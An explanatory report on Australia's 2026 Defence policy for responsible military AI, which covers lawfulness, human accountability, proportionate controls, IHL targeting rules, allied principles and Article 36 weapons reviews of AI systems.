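# Legal compliance, human accountability and proportionate testing of military AI

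## The three requirements and where they come from

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to schedule repairs, sort satellite images, recommend targets and steer munitions. Similar software can perform all of these tasks, but the harm from a mistake can range from a mechanic's wasted afternoon to civilian deaths. Since 2020 the United States, NATO, the United Kingdom and Australia have each published principles meant to cover all these uses. They share three requirements: the use of AI must be lawful, people must answer for it, and people must keep its risks in check.

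Australia's version is the newest of the four. The Australian Department of Defence published it in March 2026, with a 2025 copyright line, as *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025). Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) covered the release on 19 March. The eleven-page document is a departmental policy that instructs Defence's own people.

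### Whom the policy binds

The policy applies to the Department of Defence, the Australian Defence Force (ADF) and the Australian Submarine Agency. It expressly includes two intelligence bodies inside the department, the Defence Intelligence Organisation and the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation. Contractors are not listed, so the policy applies to them only through the terms of their contracts with Defence.

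The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the agency for signals intelligence and cyber security, is outside the Defence policy and follows its own framework. *Ethical AI in ASD* lists five principles: lawful and appropriate use; support for human decisions; reliability and security; accuracy and fairness; and accountability, with transparency and explainability. In her foreword to the full document (Australian Signals Directorate, 2023), published three years before the Defence policy, director-general Rachel Noble promised that human judgement would stay at the centre of the agency's decisions. The framework and the policy overlap heavily, but a team that builds something for both ASD and the ADF has to satisfy both.

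The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the government-wide AI policy, exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence community from it (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). Defence may voluntarily adopt parts of the policy where this does not compromise national security (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025).

The Defence policy covers the "research, design, development, deployment, use and decommissioning" of AI. It applies to every kind of AI, whether used for fighting or administration, including frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at the time. Defence takes its definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which defines it roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition includes both a chatbot that drafts emails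 and a drone that recognises tanks.

### What the three requirements say

Defence states them in a few lines, and the exact words matter later.

1. Lawfulness. Defence must keep to "Australia's domestic law and international legal obligations" in its use of every technology, whether or not AI is part of it.
2. Adherence to values-based principles. The use of AI must be "underpinned by individual accountability" and also "bounded by consideration of impacts on humans". The AI has to be explainable, reliable and secure, with a design that serves to "mitigate unintended bias and unintentional harm".
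3. Proportionate controls. "Risks will be managed through proportionate control measures."

Accountability heads the policy's list of values, but it first appears earlier, under lawfulness. There Defence calls human judgement and accountability "central to lawful, legitimate and responsible use of AI" and requires an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to answer for each AI capability at its current life-cycle stage. The principles also require every outcome to be attributable to such an official. A project manager might weigh a value against cost or speed, but may not do so with a condition of lawful use. Putting a requirement under the heading "Lawfulness" does not create a new legal duty, but a project that cannot name its officer fails two of the policy's requirements.

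Commentators tend to describe the requirement on controls too narrowly. *Australia's defence AI policy* (2026), by the compliance-software company 6clicks, for example, describes it as requiring testing, training and evaluation "commensurate with the consequence of failure". That phrase is not in Defence's policy, which says controls must be "proportionate to likely and potential consequences, including unintended outcomes". The policy's wording is wider in two ways. First, it covers the consequences of a system that works exactly as its designers intended. For example, software might find targets correctly but ten times faster than staff can check them, which would change the danger to civilians even though nothing had failed. Second, the word "potential" covers outcomes that are improbable but grave, which an estimate of the likely failures would leave out.

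Testing is only one part of the requirement, so a system could pass every test and still fall short because nobody trained its users. Defence describes its controls as layers of policies, processes, training and procedures, with continuing assurance and a review after action. The controls include test and evaluation, reviews after incidents, reporting, oversight, a clear chain of custody and the Accountable Officer's written acceptance of the system's risks and limits.

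Test and evaluation means measuring what a system does, under stated conditions, to decide whether and how it may be used. Suppose a program labels vehicles in drone footage. To test it, testers run it on footage whose contents they already know, some shot in clear daylight and some through dust, and count the tanks it missed and the lorries it labelled as tanks. Evaluation means judging those results. The program might be good enough to sort daylight footage for an analyst who will look again, but not good enough to use in dust at all. Defence requires "robust" test and evaluation but gives no further detail. The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) criticises this lack of detail, because AI can behave unpredictably and perform unreliably in the conditions where armed forces operate.

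### The rules of war behind "lawfulness"

The international obligations in the policy include human rights law and international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war and is also called the law of armed conflict. Much of IHL is in the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements them. Three IHL rules apply whenever someone plans an attack.

Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. A gun crew may fire on an enemy tank crossing a bridge, but not on the bus full of civilians behind it.

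Proportionality applies once there is a lawful target. It forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A single enemy supply lorry is a lawful target, but if it is parked beside a crowded market and the only available bomb would kill dozens of shoppers, attacking it would almost certainly break the rule.

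Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. Planners must do what is feasible to verify the target and choose means and methods that limit civilian harm. Before striking a warehouse full of rockets, a commander should look at recent images in case families have moved in. If the rockets will still be there at midnight, the commander should also consider waiting until the workers next door have gone home.

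"Proportionality" in this sense has almost nothing to do with "proportionate controls", and confusing the two leads to bad compliance work. The IHL rule applies to a single attack, which is illegal if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, however well the weapon was tested. The policy requirement covers a system over its whole life and calls for safeguards that match the consequences the system could have. Its wording does not include military advantage, so an official who argues that a tool needs less testing because it is so useful in battle is wrongly applying the IHL comparison to the policy requirement.

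### Weapons, decision support and office tools

The same eleven pages cover all AI, but the risks depend heavily on what kind of system is in question.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This is close to the definition in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Such weapons are older than the present debate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Israel's Harpy, a drone that by the early 1990s could find and destroy radar transmitters. A more recent example is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then dives onto a target), which can reportedly use AI to choose and attack targets without an operator.

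A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes, such as the choice of a target. It need not be attached to a weapon. For example, it may rank buildings by how likely each is to contain an enemy headquarters, and people may die because of that ranking.

An office tool does administrative work such as drafting, searching, translating or planning shifts. Most users of military AI will use it in this form. GenAI.mil, a project in the US strategy of January 2026, is meant to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models.

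These categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest, because how people use a system matters as much as what it can do. Just Security describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can find and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, a human operator still had to approve each engagement. The drones were therefore capable of autonomy but operated as what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Even this definition leaves it unclear whether a swarm sent against one formation of tanks may hunt them down one by one if they scatter before the drones arrive.

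An office tool can also become decision support without any change to its code. A chatbot that an analyst uses to tidy up grammar is an office tool, but it becomes decision support if the analyst has it summarise intelligence reports for a target file. Someone applying the Australian policy should therefore classify a tool by its use, and reclassify it when the use changes.

### The allied versions

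Defence says it aligned its values-based principles with Australia's 2019 AI Ethics Framework and the 2024 edition of the government-wide policy. A second edition of the government-wide policy replaced the first in December 2025, three months before Defence published its own policy. Defence also presents its policy as carrying out international commitments, including two from the 2023 and 2024 summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States promoted. When the United States announced the endorsements of the declaration, the Pentagon's policy chief, Sasha Baker, described it as a basis for common understanding among states.

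Some of the phrasing has a longer history. Australia's "informed judgement and care" closely resembles NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which matches the wording of the American principles of 2020.

| Text | Lawfulness | Values-based principles | Proportionate controls | Evidence of standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (2022) | Separate commitment to obey national and international law | Human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, reliability | Existing safety and regulation regimes | In use in 2025 |
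| US (2020) | No separate principle; existing law applies | Responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable | Testing within defined uses; ability to deactivate | Unclear since January 2026 |
| NATO (2021) | Lawfulness | Responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, bias mitigation | Testing within defined uses; governability | Revised July 2024 |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Compliance with international law; legal reviews | Accountability, auditable methods, measures against unintended bias | Rigorous testing; safeguards against failure | Australia implementing it in March 2026 |

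The match is weakest on proportionate controls. The US and NATO principles call for testing within defined uses, but neither set has a separate principle that scales controls to risk.

The evidence of each text's standing is also uneven, and all of it predates the end of 2026, so anyone bound by an allied text should check for a later edition. The British principles, set out in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022), have the clearest record of use. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) records that each part of the ministry nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer after the directive JSP 936 appeared. The government's website now labels the 2022 paper as a publication of the Johnson government, but the label does not mean that the paper has been withdrawn.

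The American position is less clear. The Department of Defense formally adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, as Lopez (2020) reported in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). The strategy does not include the five principles. Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it and to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The strategy also requires officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, and it sets up a board that can waive requirements that are not in statute. The board could presumably waive the 2020 principles, since they are not in statute.

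However, Hegseth did not repeal anything by name. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy does not rescind earlier policy on human control, but warns that commanders may read that policy differently or ignore it. That policy includes Directive 3000.09, which requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. By July 2026 the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the deadline fell no later than October.

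### Neither statute nor targeting doctrine

Sources disagree about how much force the Australian policy has. 6clicks, which sells software for meeting such obligations, presents it as a binding and operational framework. An article in The Conversation describes it as more like "a statement of intent", with little on monitoring, resourcing and reporting. Both descriptions are partly right. The policy sets firm duties for Defence staff, who must, for example, document each transfer of accountability and seek legal advice early when AI is going into a weapon. But it has no timetable or penalties. Parliament did not pass it, and Defence can revise it without asking Parliament. Breaking the policy is not in itself a breach of the law, though the same conduct may well break a statute or IHL.

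It is not targeting doctrine either; the ADF keeps its instructions on lawful attack in two other publications, ADF-I-3 *Targeting* and ADF-I-0 *Law of Armed Conflict*. A contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a case in which an Australian commander receives a strike recommendation from a coalition partner's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94 and ninety seconds to decide. Distinction, proportionality and precaution all apply, but published Australian doctrine has no settled method for applying them to a machine's recommendation. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's. The contributor thinks that in practice, Australians in coalitions work to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool.

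Assaad, Dorsey and Renic gathered proposals for building assurance into each stage, from design and procurement to legal review and use, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal*. They treat the interpretation of existing law as a separate, pressing problem because officers increasingly base their decisions on what a system has selected and shown them.

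## Finding which laws apply to a system

Australia's policy requires every use of AI in Defence to be lawful, but leaves staff to work out which laws apply to each system. The applicable laws, like the system's classification, depend on how it is used. A program that recognises lorries in photographs raises few legal questions when it counts vehicles in a depot, but many when it helps decide which lorries to bomb.

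### Four steps

1. Describe the system: what goes in, what comes out, who sees the output, what they do next and where they do it. The Australian Department of Defence requires AI to perform reliably against "well-defined use cases", so a project should have this description already. "Image classification" is too vague. "Flags people near the fence at night so that a guard can check the live camera" is about right.
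2. Sort each use by what its output does to people.
3. List the domestic law, IHL and human rights law that the use engages, and what each requires.
4. Record who gave the legal advice, when, and on what facts.

| Effect of the output | Example | Law to open first |
|---|---|---|
| Touches no identifiable person | Predicting when a truck needs new brakes | Public finance and governance |
| Shapes a decision about someone's rights or interests | Ranking applicants for a security clearance | Privacy, discrimination and administrative law |
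| Guides a search, an interception or a detention | Flagging a boat for boarding | The statute that grants the power; human rights law; IHL in armed conflict |
| Guides or carries out an attack | Nominating a building as a target | IHL, including weapons review; war crimes law; service discipline |

The government-wide civilian policy instead covers uses whose failure or misuse could cause more than insignificant harm, according to ACS (2025), the professional body for Australia's technology workers. That test does not suit targeting tools, because they help to kill people even when they work perfectly.

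The facts that legal advice relies on matter as much as the name of the lawyer who gave it. A legal officer might clear a tool assuming that an analyst will check every flag against live video. If staff shortages later stop these checks, the advice no longer covers the tool, and nobody is likely to notice unless the officer wrote the assumption down.

### What domestic law demands

Defence's exemption from the government-wide AI policy extends to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, but not to the Privacy Act 1988. From 10 December 2026 the Act requires organisations to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), sets out three conditions in the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026):

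- the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it;
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests;
- the program uses personal information about that person.

A program that only recommends can meet the first condition, so having a human make the final decision does not remove the duty. A tool that ranks clearance applicants probably meets all three. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the duty covers decisions made after the start date even if the program was already running, so older systems need checking too. Teams drafting the disclosure can start with the OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), issued on 30 September.

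The duty requires little of Defence, which has to state what kinds of information and decisions are involved but need not notify the person affected or offer a way to contest the result. The person has to use administrative law to contest it, for example by seeking judicial review or complaining to the Ombudsman. Agencies also do not have a good record of disclosure. In October 2025 the OAIC checked 23 agencies that had statutory authority to automate decisions and found that only 17% disclosed the practice in the information they must publish under freedom of information law.

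Privacy law also limits what staff may feed into a system. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) says in its privacy policy that it collects personal information when this is reasonably necessary for, or directly related to, its functions. Tighter limits apply to sensitive information, which includes biometric data used to identify people automatically, so adding face recognition to a camera brings its data under those limits.

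The *Privacy Act 1988* (1988), available on AustLII, makes an exception for personal information that the Defence Force reasonably believes it needs for "war or warlike operations", peacekeeping or disaster relief outside Australia. The OAIC's *Permitted general situations* (2019) explains that the exception lifts only some of the privacy principles, mainly those on collecting sensitive information and on using or disclosing personal information. The defence intelligence agencies have had their own exemption, which the Australian Law Reform Commission discusses in *Rationale for the exemption of the intelligence and defence intelligence agencies*. That account predates the agencies' current names, so anyone relying on the exemption should check the current Act.

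The Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 regulates how officials spend public money and manage risk. It requires each official to act with care and diligence, and the head of the department to maintain a system of risk oversight and internal control. An AI project therefore needs a file that shows why the purchase was a proper use of money, who had authority to approve it and what controls applied. Defence's policy also relies on the Act when Accountable Officers delegate authority, and requires them to document the delegation.

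Criminal law sets no technical standard for AI, but prosecutors can use a system's records as evidence. Division 268 of the Criminal Code makes war crimes offences under Australian law, and guilt depends on the accused person's state of mind. An officer who orders a strike after honestly relying on software that misidentified the target will rarely have committed a war crime, although Australia may still have broken IHL. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the officer had read test results showing that the software confuses ambulances with troop carriers. Commanders can also be liable for crimes by their forces that they knew about or recklessly ignored.

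Service discipline can supply the penalties that the AI policy lacks. Under the Defence Force Discipline Act 1982, a member of the ADF commits an offence by disobeying a lawful command, failing to comply with a general order or performing a duty negligently. If a commander orders that nobody may nominate a target based only on the software's output, an operator who does so risks a charge even if the target was lawful. The Act does not cover most civilian staff, who are instead subject to the public service code of conduct.

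Human rights law applies alongside these statutes. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects life, liberty and privacy, and continues to apply during war.

### Questions to ask of a recommendation

IHL requires a commander who receives a target recommendation from software to assess it roughly as they would a scout's report, by asking how reliable it is, what else supports it, and whether it is still true.

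The first step is to establish what someone has verified apart from the AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, recommends in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that users never rely on AI output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and that they cross-check it against all other intelligence reasonably available. The check has to be independent, because an analyst who confirms a flag by looking at the same blurred drone image adds little. If doubt remains about whether a person, or an object normally used by civilians, is a lawful target, Additional Protocol I requires that the person or object be presumed civilian.

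IHL does not set a tolerable error rate, and a classifier's advertised accuracy can be badly misleading. If 20 of the 1,000 lorries on a district's roads carry troops, a classifier that flags 95% of military lorries and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones will flag 19 military lorries and 49 civilian ones. About 72% of its flags will be wrong, even though it labels 95% of all the lorries correctly. An independent check that rejects nine in ten of the false flags and none of the true ones would leave about five civilian lorries among the 24 still flagged, or roughly one in five.

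Attacking everything on that list would be unlawful. The same classifier might be acceptable if the unit used its flags only to send a second drone to look. A legal officer therefore needs to know the share of nominations that are still wrong after checking, in the district where the unit will use the tool.

The age of the data matters more for some targets than for others. A tank is a military objective by its nature and remains one. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that a civilian vehicle borrowed by soldiers is a lawful target only while they are using it. A six-hour-old image may be enough to identify the tank, though the tank may have moved, but it is nearly useless for judging whether soldiers are still using the vehicle. Training data can also become outdated, because an enemy that learns what the software looks for will change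 its behaviour.

Some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties when assessing proportionality, and commanders treat the estimate as one source among several. Commanders need to know whether it counts families who arrived after the last image was taken, and foreseeable indirect harm such as a hospital losing power. The expected military advantage is harder to automate because it depends on the commander's own plan and on how the wider battle is going. Precaution also involves asking whether looking again, using a different weapon or waiting another hour would spare civilians.

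### Can a system comply with IHL?

In 2023 a House of Lords committee called for international agreement on the criteria for "a system to be compliant with IHL" and said that non-compliant systems should be prohibited. The UK Government's reply, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), applied the standard to how weapons are used rather than to the systems themselves, saying that Britain's weapons "must be used in a manner which is compliant with IHL". *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), from the Dutch security think tank HCSS, points out that such differences matter when states use a term to justify their conduct.

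There is a serious case for the committee's wording. Part of IHL applies to the weapon itself, prohibiting weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. Whether a weapon falls under that ban depends on its reliability, accuracy and predictability, which engineers can measure. Supporters can also argue that civilians are safer if the right targets are hit, whether a person or a machine identified them, and that software does not get tired or frightened. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes the fatigue and cognitive overload that lead human drone pilots into error, and notes the claim that autonomous weapons could make war more humane. Even the ICRC has slipped into the shorthand in *We cannot let AI be deployed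 on battlefield without oversight and regulation*, which refers to AI systems and "their likely compliance" with IHL.

In April 2025, the ICRC told the UN that the duty to obey the law falls on the people who use a system, not on the system. Its first reason is that states and armed groups act only through people, and the treaty rules on precaution address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Its second is that many legal judgements depend on context. In the ICRC's example, a civilian steals weapons from a military base during a war. The law still protects the thief from attack if the motive is personal gain, but a thief who is taking the weapons to help the enemy loses that protection while the act lasts. A camera would record the same movements in both cases. Surrender is also hard to judge, since some states read a white flag as giving up and others as a request to talk.

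The argument from context is partly a claim about what machines can do, so better machines could weaken it. They would not weaken the argument from the text, because even if a machine judged every thief correctly, the duty would still belong to a person until states changed the law. But the text does not show that a person judges better than a machine. If a tool identifies civilians more reliably, the duty to take feasible precautions gives a commander a reason to use it, and the ICRC accepts that careful use of such tools can improve compliance.

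An indiscriminate system is unlawful under IHL whoever uses it, but no system can guarantee that the people using it will comply. "IHL-compliant" on a supplier's data sheet can mean at most that people could use the product lawfully in the conditions for which it was tested. In the ICRC's reading, the user of an autonomous weapon must judge, when activating it, whether every strike it might make across the whole area and period of its operation would be lawful.

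### One classifier, three uses

Suppose Defence has a program that labels people, vehicles and boats in images, and first installs it on the cameras around a base in Queensland. When the program flags something, a guard looks at a screen. The Privacy Act covers the footage, and the Defence Act covers what guards on defence premises may do, such as asking for identification. If the base later matches faces against pass photographs, the limits on sensitive information apply. If guards turn a contractor away because of a match and the contractor loses work as a result, the new disclosure duty probably applies too. In peacetime, IHL barely applies to this use, and a false alarm only sends a guard out to check.

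Defence then runs the program on images from patrol aircraft north of Australia. When the program flags a vessel, a patrol boat now goes out, and its crew may board the vessel and detain the people on it. The Maritime Powers Act 2013 governs the boarding, the law of the sea requires rescue of people in distress, and human rights law restricts detention and the return of people to danger. If the government formally calls out the ADF for a security operation, staff also need the latest version of the *Defence Act 1903* on the Federal Register of Legislation, which includes provisions on "reasonable and necessary force". The overseas privacy exception does not cover routine border surveillance, even on the high seas, because such work is not war, peacekeeping or relief. The most dangerous mistake is now to miss a boat, because it may be sinking.

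Finally, the ADF deploys to a war overseas, and an intelligence cell uses the program to nominate lorries as targets. All the IHL rules on attack now apply, backed by the war crimes offences. The Defence Force can now rely on the privacy exception. In the ICRC's view, the program also needs a weapons review because it is now part of how people use a weapon. The label "lorry" was enough for the guard in Queensland, but the intelligence cell cannot tell from it whether the lorry carries soldiers or families.

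### How a change of use goes unnoticed

Nobody altered the code between the base and the war, so no software release prompted anyone to seek fresh advice. The UK Government describes renewed legal review as appropriate when "a system update" materially changes a weapon or capability, which did not happen here. For decision-support systems, the ICRC recommends a new review whenever people use the system in a new way, even if the software is the same. Australia's duty to document transfers of accountability might not cover the change in use, because it applies when a system moves from one life-cycle stage to the next. The classifier was in service throughout, so all three uses could fall under one entry.

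A system's use usually changes in small, sensible steps. An analyst on a short posting keeps an old account, a technician connects another camera feed, and someone pastes a flagged image into a target file because it is useful. The purchasing record still describes the system as "image classification", and a contract that permits "any lawful use" does not prompt anyone to ask which law now applies.

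A log of use can reveal changes in how a system is used that a version history will not, if it records who held accounts, which sensors fed the program, where it ran and where its outputs went. For example, it would immediately show a new account for a targeting cell or exports arriving in a target folder. Armed forces already keep much of this material. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) lists operating procedures, logbooks and after-action reviews among the tools armed forces use to govern conduct on the battlefield. At fixed intervals and before every deployment, someone has to compare the log with the facts the legal officer relied on, and ask for new advice wherever the two differ.

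## Reviewing AI weapons under Article 36

A state has to check a new weapon itself as well as each later use of it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges every party to determine whether using a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a weapons review. The duty begins when a state studies a weapon and continues through its development, acquisition and adoption, according to the text in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*.

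A state may not field a weapon if every use of it would be unlawful, but if only some uses would be, it may field the weapon with conditions that rule those uses out. Reviewers have to consider every rule of international law that applies to their state, so allies can reach different conclusions about the same weapon. Australia, for example, has joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not.

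Australia's AI policy paraphrases the Article 36 duty loosely. In the passage that The Cove quotes, the purpose of a review is to ensure that use "in some, or all circumstances, is lawful". Under a literal reading, a munition that is lawful in open desert would pass even if nobody had considered its effects in a town. The treaty requires a review to consider those effects too, so reviewers should work from the treaty.

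The duty is also much older than the policy, since Australia joined the Protocol in 1991. Australia gave a paper titled "The Australian Article 36 Review Process" to a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in 2018, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

### Which states must review, and who does the work

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Australia and the United Kingdom. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, which suggests that most parties are in breach of Article 36.

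The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, but both review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it even though it has not joined the treaty. Buchan derives a narrower duty from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige every state to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Buchan argues that a state cannot do this without checking weapons before it fields them. This duty would not require a review during research or development, and the reviewer would only have to consider IHL.

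Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure, but the ICRC's *Review of new weapons* reads it as implying a permanent and mandatory one. Buchan thinks that a temporary committee or a single official is enough, and that even a field commander can review a weapon with a legal adviser's help. For AI, the ICRC's reading is safer to follow because a field commander's lawyer can rarely question the engineers who trained a model. Buchan accepts that field reviewers may lack the technical knowledge they need.

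### The steps of a review

US military lawyers ask whether a weapon falls into a prohibited category, whether its design causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough set out these questions in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. With the other rules that Article 36 brings in, a review goes roughly like this:

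1. Define what is under review: the munition, its sensors, the exact software version and the way troops will use it.
2. Look for a treaty that bans this kind of weapon outright.
3. Ask whether the weapon is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering. The answer depends mostly on the warhead, so AI seldom changes it.
4. Ask whether troops can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects. For AI weapons this is usually the hardest step.
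5. Check the state's other obligations, such as environmental and human rights treaties.
6. Write down the conditions on use.

The evidence includes test results, computer modelling, technical specifications and studies of the weapon's effects on health and the environment. Reviewers have to understand how the developers trained the system and what the tests measured, but they do not need to be engineers.

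Conditions of approval can limit a weapon's targets, places and times of use, and users. A review might approve a munition only for use against armoured vehicles, more than two kilometres from any town, for flights of up to 20 minutes, with an operator who can call off the attack. Reviewers can also ask for training or changes to the rules of engagement. The conditions help only if they are included in the operators' instructions. Buchan sees informing commanders about lawful use as part of a review's purpose.

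A favourable review establishes only that a weapon is lawful, so a project still has to meet the other two Australian requirements. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons* warns against leaving responsible AI to the lawyer at the end of a project, because lawyers assess law and policy and are not ethicists.

The Australian policy asks for early legal advice but does not specify at which stages staff need a review. Some states conduct a single review late in the purchase, according to *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020). Sanders and Copeland consider this suitable for traditional weapons, but expect that reviews of autonomous weapons will need constant revision throughout the weapons' lives.

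A project team could reasonably plan a preliminary review before it commits to a design, a full review before the weapon enters service, and another after any change that undermines the earlier findings. The preliminary review costs little compared with buying 5,000 munitions and then discovering that they have no means of calling off an attack.

### What machine learning changes

*The weapon that changes after you field it*, a barrister's commentary for defence firms from Pump Court Chambers, explains that an AI system in service may no longer be the one that the lawyers assessed. A rifle, by contrast, stays practically the same after it passes its tests.

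A trained model's behaviour depends on its training data and the setting in which it is used. A model that learned to recognise tanks on dry grassland may do badly in snow, even though its code is the same. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network gives a particular answer. A reviewer therefore cannot deduce from the design how the weapon will behave in a particular setting, such as farmland, and has to rely on tests that included that setting.

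Test results serve as legal evidence in an Article 36 review. If the trials included no civilian vehicles, the results cannot show that the weapon would leave tractors alone, even though they may show that it finds tanks. The reviewer needs error rates for each type of environment, since an average can hide a dangerously high rate in one of them.

Lawyers should see the trial plan while the testers can still change it. Pump Court Chambers' *Compliance is proved not asserted* makes the same argument to manufacturers, warning that they may otherwise have to pay full price to repeat trials. The writer sells this kind of advice, but the reasoning is sound.

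Retraining is harder to fit into Article 36, which applies to a "new" weapon and was written with hardware in mind. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, note that small changes to a dataset or training process can change a model's behaviour significantly and in ways that are hard to interpret. An update that looks trivial may therefore create a new weapon in the legal sense, while a complete rewrite of the operator's menus may not.

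Frequent updates are also normal for AI. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* compares buying some AI systems to buying a service rather than goods, because they must keep changing to remain safe and effective. A single review at a fixed point in the purchase does not suit a product that has no final version.

### Is decision-support software a means or method of warfare?

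A decision-support system does not fire weapons itself, so it needs a review only if it counts as a "means or method of warfare", a phrase the Protocol does not define.

The case against reviewing software that informs attacks is that maps, binoculars and weather forecasts also inform them, and no state reviews those as weapons. Reviewing every such tool would overwhelm a small legal office. In addition, a person decides whether to attack, and the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to that decision whatever software informed it.

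*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues instead that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. This argument is stronger for software that controls most of the process than for a program that only gives an analyst a list.

The better ground for reviewing target-ranking software under Article 36 is that it is a "method of warfare". A method is a way of fighting, and a headquarters that takes most of its targets from such software fights differently from one that does not. The software also differs from a map, because an officer can check a map against the ground but may have no way to see why the software ranked one house above another. If the software makes the same error every night, officers who approve its targets one at a time may never notice the pattern, but a review before use could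 find it.

A contributor to The Cove cites two legal scholars, Klaudia Klonowska on Article 36 review of decision-support systems and Damian Copeland on AI as a method of warfare. Drawing on their work, the contributor asks whether a decision-support system needs another review when someone updates, retrains or replaces its model. The contributor wants Defence to publish what would trigger a review of a system already in service, and gives the US government's termination of its Anthropic contract in February 2026 as an example of how suddenly a supplier can change.

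Until states agree on which software needs review, a sensible rule is to review any software that identifies or ranks targets or estimates civilian harm, and exempt other software. The review can be short because it doesn't need to assess whether the software itself causes unnecessary suffering. It should focus on how often and where the output is wrong, and whether the people who receive it could tell.

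### How the American system divides the work

Wood and Hamilton distinguish three American processes that people often call "review".

| Process | Question | Who answers it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-of-war review | Could forces lawfully use this weapon? | An authorised lawyer | Before fielding, and after modification |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Does this autonomous weapon meet Pentagon policy? | Three senior officials at each stage | Before formal development and before fielding |
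| Test and evaluation | What can the weapon do, and where does it fail? | Testers | During development and after changes |

The processes rely on much of the same evidence, but a weapon can pass one and fail another. For example, an autonomous weapon might be lawful in a remote stretch of sea but fail the senior review because its operators cannot easily switch it off.

The law-of-war review has existed since 1974, three years before the Protocol. A central legal division conducts it in the Army. If soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, the original opinion lapses and the division has to review the weapon again.

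The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out the senior review that a project team works through.

1. Check whether the directive applies. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons.
2. Check for an exemption and document it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects rather than people, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against objects.
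3. Seek approval before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, examine the design. It has to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", keep attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. The project also needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
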